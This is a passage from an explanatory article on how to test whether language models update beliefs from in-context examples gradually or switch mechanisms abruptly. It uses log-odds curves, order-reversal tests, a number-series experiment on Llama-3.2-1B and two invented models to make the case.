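For context length, fitting the log-odds is better than fitting the accuracy, but even log-odds can mislead when the evidence is random. The earlier example compared a coin that lands Tails 60% of the time with a fair one. Each Tails adds 0.18 to the log-odds and each Heads subtracts 0.22. After 100 flips, an ideal reasoner's log-odds have risen by 2.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Single curves will wander up and down, and the breakpoint formula will often fit the wandering better than a straight line does. BIC doesn't correct for this because it assumes independent errors, whereas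 a run of Tails raises every later point on the curve.

A researcher who knows both possible sources can calculate the exact evidence in the sequence and plot the model's log-odds against that total instead of the number of flips. An ideal reasoner's points then fall on a straight line, whichever way the flips happened to land. A bend or a jump would mean that the model had begun to respond differently to the same amount of evidence.

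Sometimes a researcher sees only a model's choices. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) deals with this by separately describing how each agent accumulates evidence and how it turns beliefs into choices. The choice rule can range from always picking the most probable option to choosing almost at random. Separating the two is useful because a strict choice rule makes gradual changes in belief look abrupt. But choices alone can't always determine both parts. If the probability of a choice is σ(τL), where L is the log-odds and τ is the strictness of the rule, then doubling τ and halving L leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

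### Making the task larger

Another obvious test is to enlarge the task and see whether the change in behavior sharpens, as a true phase transition would. But a gradual learner can pass this test too, as the invented model did when its starting log-odds fell from −10 to −100. If the log-odds start at −B and every example adds k, the crossover point N* is B/k and the transition width W is 4.39/k, as before. Dividing the width by the crossover point cancels k:

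W/N* = 4.39/B

The relative width therefore depends only on how strongly the learner disbelieved the pattern at the start. It is 0.64 when B is 6.9, as in the coin example with odds of 1,000 to 1, and 0.09 when B is 50.

Larger tasks often have larger values of B. In the word-layout task, Kowalyshyn and colleagues gave the 16-word grid a 96-bit penalty, which makes B about 67. Steady evidence would then give a relative width of 7%, and a larger grid would give a smaller width because it has more links to list. Sharper curves on larger grids would therefore fit this account and percolation equally well.

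The result also depends on how evidence adds up. The next table gives the relative width for a learner whose log-odds grow in proportion to N, one whose log-odds grow with the square root of N, and one whose log-odds are −B + 2 ln N:

| Initial disbelief (B) | Proportional to N | Square root of N | Logarithm of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 2.67 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 2.67 |
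| 100 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 2.67 |

The logarithmic learner never sharpens, because its log-odds rise by the same amount each time N triples, wherever the crossover is. All three learners are gradual, but a failure to sharpen doesn't rule out a reorganization, because a reorganization that took ten times as long on a task ten times as large wouldn't sharpen either.

The absolute width of the transition is more useful, because the early slope of the log-odds predicts it if each example adds the same amount of evidence. If the log-odds rise by 0.5 per example, the probability should take about nine examples to climb from 10% to 90%, whatever the size of the task. If it climbs that far within two examples, the evidence must have started to count for more as the crossover approached. The cause might be a reorganization or a few unusually informative examples.

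This comparison should use single prompts, because curves averaged over prompts sharpen more slowly as B grows. When the evidence is random, the crossover comes earlier in some prompts than in others. Quadrupling B cuts the relative width of a single prompt's transition to a quarter but only halves the relative spread of the crossover points. On a large task, the width of the average curve therefore mostly reflects random differences between the prompts' examples.

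*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) proves that, in the limit of infinite context length, attention has a phase transition in the strict sense. The transition occurs at a critical value of β, the factor that multiplies the attention scores before softmax. This value grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Attention draws the tokens' representations together when β is below the critical value and leaves them essentially unchanged when β is above it.

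A simplified case shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose one token's score is one unit higher than those of n others, which are all equal. Its share of the attention is

e^β / (e^β + n)

which is one half when β equals ln n. If β is always 10% below ln n, the share approaches 0 as n grows, and if β is always 10% above, the share approaches 1. The limit has a real break, yet the formula is the same on both sides of it. And if β is fixed, as it is when one model simply reads a longer prompt, there is no jump. The token's share then falls from 90% to 10% only as the number of competitors grows 81-fold.

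### Reversing the order

If the examples in a prompt are independent and come from one unchanging source, an ideal reasoner adds up the log-odds from each, so it reaches the same posterior in any order. To test whether a model does the same, a researcher presents the evidence for A before the evidence for B, then reverses the order, asks the same final question each time, and compares the model's log-odds.

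A variant changes the position of one piece of evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* uses ten-item contexts with the same item in position 1, 4, 7 or 10 and the same neutral padding in the other nine. An order-invariant model would give the same probability for all four positions. The largest position effect appeared in a classifier, the only model compared that didn't give its probability as text. Only 14 of 2,000 cases had enough suitable padding for a sixteen-item context.

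Departures from this ideal seem to be common. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), language models estimated an unknown function from a series of data points. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for this task, reaches the same final state regardless of the order of the points, but the language models' results could change with the order. *BayesBench* (2026) reports that beliefs recorded turn by turn reveal departures from rational updating that accuracy on the final turn can miss, so it makes sense to record beliefs at every turn.

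An average that doesn't depend on order can also hide large effects in individual prompts. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), rearranging twelve demonstrations left the average margin between the answers unchanged but moved the margin by more than one unit of log-odds in half of the prompts. Some attention heads favored the later demonstrations and others counteracted them, so the two biases could cancel on average. Disabling 24 of the counteracting heads made the model favor whichever label came last.

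A gradual learner can also be sensitive to the order of its examples, so order sensitivity doesn't establish a reorganization. Suppose a learner starts with even odds between answers A and B, and each new example first shrinks its accumulated log-odds by 5%, then moves them 0.5 toward the answer it supports. After 20 examples for A and 20 for B, presented in separate blocks, the log-odds favor whichever answer came last by 4.1. If later examples count for less, a gradual learner can favor the earlier answer instead. For example, if total evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, the first 16 contribute 4 units and the next 16 only 1.7, so the answer that came first stays ahead.

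A better test for lock-in is to vary the length of the first block. If memory fades or later examples count for less, lengthening that block changes the final log-odds gradually. If the model switches to a new mechanism and then tends to stay with it, the final log-odds should jump when the first block becomes long enough to trigger the switch.

Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, varied the first block in this way, using small transformers they had trained. The models saw between 0 and 20 examples of a linear function, then between 0 and 20 of a quadratic one, and had to predict a new value of the quadratic. More linear examples generally led to larger errors. When only a few quadratic examples followed, the first few linear examples caused most of the added error. When more quadratic examples followed, the error rose almost in a straight line as the first block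 grew. None of this looks like a jump, but each point is an average over 1,000 batches, which could hide jumps in single sequences.

This persistence may even be correct updating from a false assumption. The training sequences never changed function partway through, so a perfect learner of that data would also try to fit one function to all the examples. Models that trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones afterwards recovered fastest when the prompt switched to quadratic, but did much worse when it switched from quadratic to linear. Rød and colleagues see this as a sign that later training had made the models forget earlier skills. The prompts for the two directions also end with different questions, so they don't present the same evidence in reverse order.

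### A number series that changes its mean

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained language model, a list of random whole numbers between 0 and 999, each of which is a single token for this model. The first 1,000 numbers came from a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and then the mean jumped to 700. At each comma, the researchers read the probability the model gave to every possible next number and calculated the mean and standard deviation of this predicted distribution.

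The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value. The standard deviation rose sharply and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The activations followed a similar path between two regions, one for each source.

For comparison, the researchers calculated the predictions of an ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one normal distribution. If n₁ numbers come from the old source and n₂ from the new one, and t is the total, then this observer's predictions have approximately

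mean = (300n₁ + 700n₂)/t

standard deviation = √(100² + 400² n₁n₂/t²)

For the series in the experiment, this gives:

| New numbers since the change | 0 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 300 | 336 | 392 | 500 | 660 |
| Standard deviation | 100 | 152 | 196 | 224 | 156 |

Llama adapted far faster than this, so it wasn't giving every number in its context equal weight, as a learner indifferent to order would. But it may still have been updating rationally, because the observer in the table assumes the source never changes. Suppose another observer assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a change at each number. A value of 700 is four standard deviations from the old mean, so two or three such numbers would lead this observer to conclude that the source had changed. If it also assumed the same spread as before, its predicted standard deviation would be back to about 105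 after ten new numbers. The model's mean adapted about as fast as this observer's would, but its standard deviation recovered much more slowly.

A single process could make the mean appear to settle long before the standard deviation does. Suppose the model's predictions mix the old and new sources, and the old source's share falls steadily. When that share is down to 5%, the mean is 680 and has completed 95% of its change, but the standard deviation is 133, still a third above its final value. At 1%, the mean is 696 and the standard deviation is 108.

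The model's path after the change fits a mixture better than a sliding estimate. If the model had moved a single bell curve from 300 to 700, the standard deviation would have stayed near 100 throughout. Steering experiments in the same paper show that the model can represent the states in between. Pushing activations in a straight line from the first source towards the second made the predictions too spread out at the halfway point, but following the curve on which the activations for intermediate means lie kept the spread much closer to 100.

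Sarfati and colleagues also alternated the two sources every 1,000 numbers, for ten stretches. The model responded faster to later changes and took a more direct path. This is evidence against a fixed rate of forgetting, which would produce the same response every time. An observer who had learned what the two sources were and that they alternated would also speed up. The speed-up is therefore good evidence that the model learned about the changes themselves, but it doesn't show whether the model switched mechanisms.

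### Forecasting the crossover from short contexts

In a fourth test, the researcher fits a curve only to results from short prompts, where the behavior is still rare, and uses it to predict the crossover point. The researcher should record this prediction before running any longer prompts.

If results on short prompts correctly predict when the behavior will take over, that favors a gradual account. The early points would contain no information about the timing of a separate mechanism that had no effect on the output before the rise. A correct prediction isn't proof, though, because it could also occur if the model kept a gradual tally that showed in the early log-odds and changed mechanism when the tally reached a threshold.

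The forecast depends heavily on the assumed formula. Suppose the log-odds are −5 after one example and −3 after nine. Three formulas pass exactly through both points:

| How the log-odds grow | Probability after 4 examples | Forecast crossover |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to N | 1.4% | 21 examples |
| With the square root of N | 1.8% | 36 examples |
| With the logarithm of N | 2.3% | 243 examples |

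The probabilities after four examples differ by less than one percentage point, but the latest crossover is more than ten times as late as the earliest. A useful forecast therefore requires very precise measurements of small probabilities, and it must give a range of crossover points that covers all the formulas consistent with those measurements.

Activation steering could make the test easier, because the persona formula of Bigelow and colleagues suggests a way to forecast behavior in long contexts from short ones. In the earlier example with b = −6, positive steering moved the crossover from 36 examples to 16. A researcher could steer a model by several amounts, using prompts of no more than 20 examples, and fit the formula to complete S-shaped curves. Setting the steering to zero in the fitted formula would then forecast the unsteered model's behavior at 36 examples. This assumes that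 steering only adds a constant to the log-odds. If steering also changes how the model uses the examples, the forecast could fail even without a reorganization.

A forecast can fail for many reasons other than a reorganization, such as a wrong formula or a model that gets worse at using long prompts. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that performance rose with more examples and then declined, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples even in larger models. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' belief updates were approximately Bayesian at first but became less so as an interaction went on. A curve fitted to the early rounds would miss this decline.

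The direction of the prediction error is weak evidence about the cause. If the behavior takes over later than predicted, fading attention to old examples or declining weights would be enough to explain the delay. If it takes over much earlier than even the fastest plausible formula predicts, those explanations don't work, and a change of mechanism is more likely. Before drawing that conclusion, the researcher should check that no unusually informative example appeared just before the rise.

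### Two models with the same accuracy curve

Studies rarely apply several of these tests to one model. Sarfati and colleagues came fairly close by combining a change of source, an ideal observer, recorded activations, and steering. They didn't compare step and smooth formulas for single series or try to forecast a change from short series.

Two invented models show why it helps to combine the tests. Both answer a question with two options, and the examples in the prompt gradually reveal a pattern that determines the right answer. In a typical prompt, the first model, the accumulator, starts with log-odds of −9.75 for the right answer. Each example that fits the pattern adds 0.5, and each contrary example subtracts 0.5.

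The second model, the switcher, has two mechanisms. One ignores the pattern and gives log-odds of −4, and the other follows it and gives log-odds of 4. The model starts with the first mechanism and changes to the second when examples that fit the pattern outnumber contrary ones by 20. It changes back only when contrary examples outnumber fitting ones by 20.

The log-odds in a typical prompt with only fitting examples are:

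| Examples | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulator | −4.75 | −2.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| Switcher | −4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both models' top choice becomes correct at the twentieth example. Suppose the exact point varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of four examples, in the same way for both models. Then their average accuracy is identical at every context length, and climbs from 10% to 90% over about ten examples. The other tests give these results:

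| Test | Accumulator | Switcher |
|---|---|---|
| Best formula for one prompt's log-odds | Straight line | Step |
| Log-odds of many prompts at 20 examples | One cluster around 0 | Two clusters, at −4 and 4 |
| Larger task with the crossover near 200, average accuracy | Relative width falls from 0.5 to 0.05 | The same |
| Larger task, one prompt's probability | Still takes about nine examples to climb | Still jumps in one example |
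| 40 fitting examples, then 30 contrary | −4.75 | 4 |
| 30 contrary examples, then 40 fitting | −4.75 | −4 |
| Forecast from the first 10 examples | Crossover at 19.5 | No crossover |

Average accuracy can't distinguish the switcher from the accumulator, even when the task grows. A dip test on the log-odds would detect the switcher's two clusters, and the order test shows its lock-in. The switcher's final log-odds are −4 when ten contrary examples follow a first block of 19 fitting ones, but 4 when the same ten follow a block of 20. The accumulator's differ by only 0.5 between those two prompts.

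Real models could be harder to tell apart. If one example in the accumulator's prompt added 10 units of evidence instead of 0.5, the accumulator's log-odds would also jump, and a forecast from the earlier examples would fail. Shuffling the prompt would distinguish the two cases, because the accumulator's jump would move with the strong example while the switcher's would stay at the twentieth position.

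A switcher can also look like an accumulator. Suppose its second mechanism takes over at exactly the log-odds the first reached, and every later example still adds 0.5. The log-odds then form a straight line, the order of the evidence makes no difference, and the forecast succeeds. None of these output tests would detect the change, but a researcher could find it by disabling parts of the model at different context lengths and seeing which ones the answer depends on.
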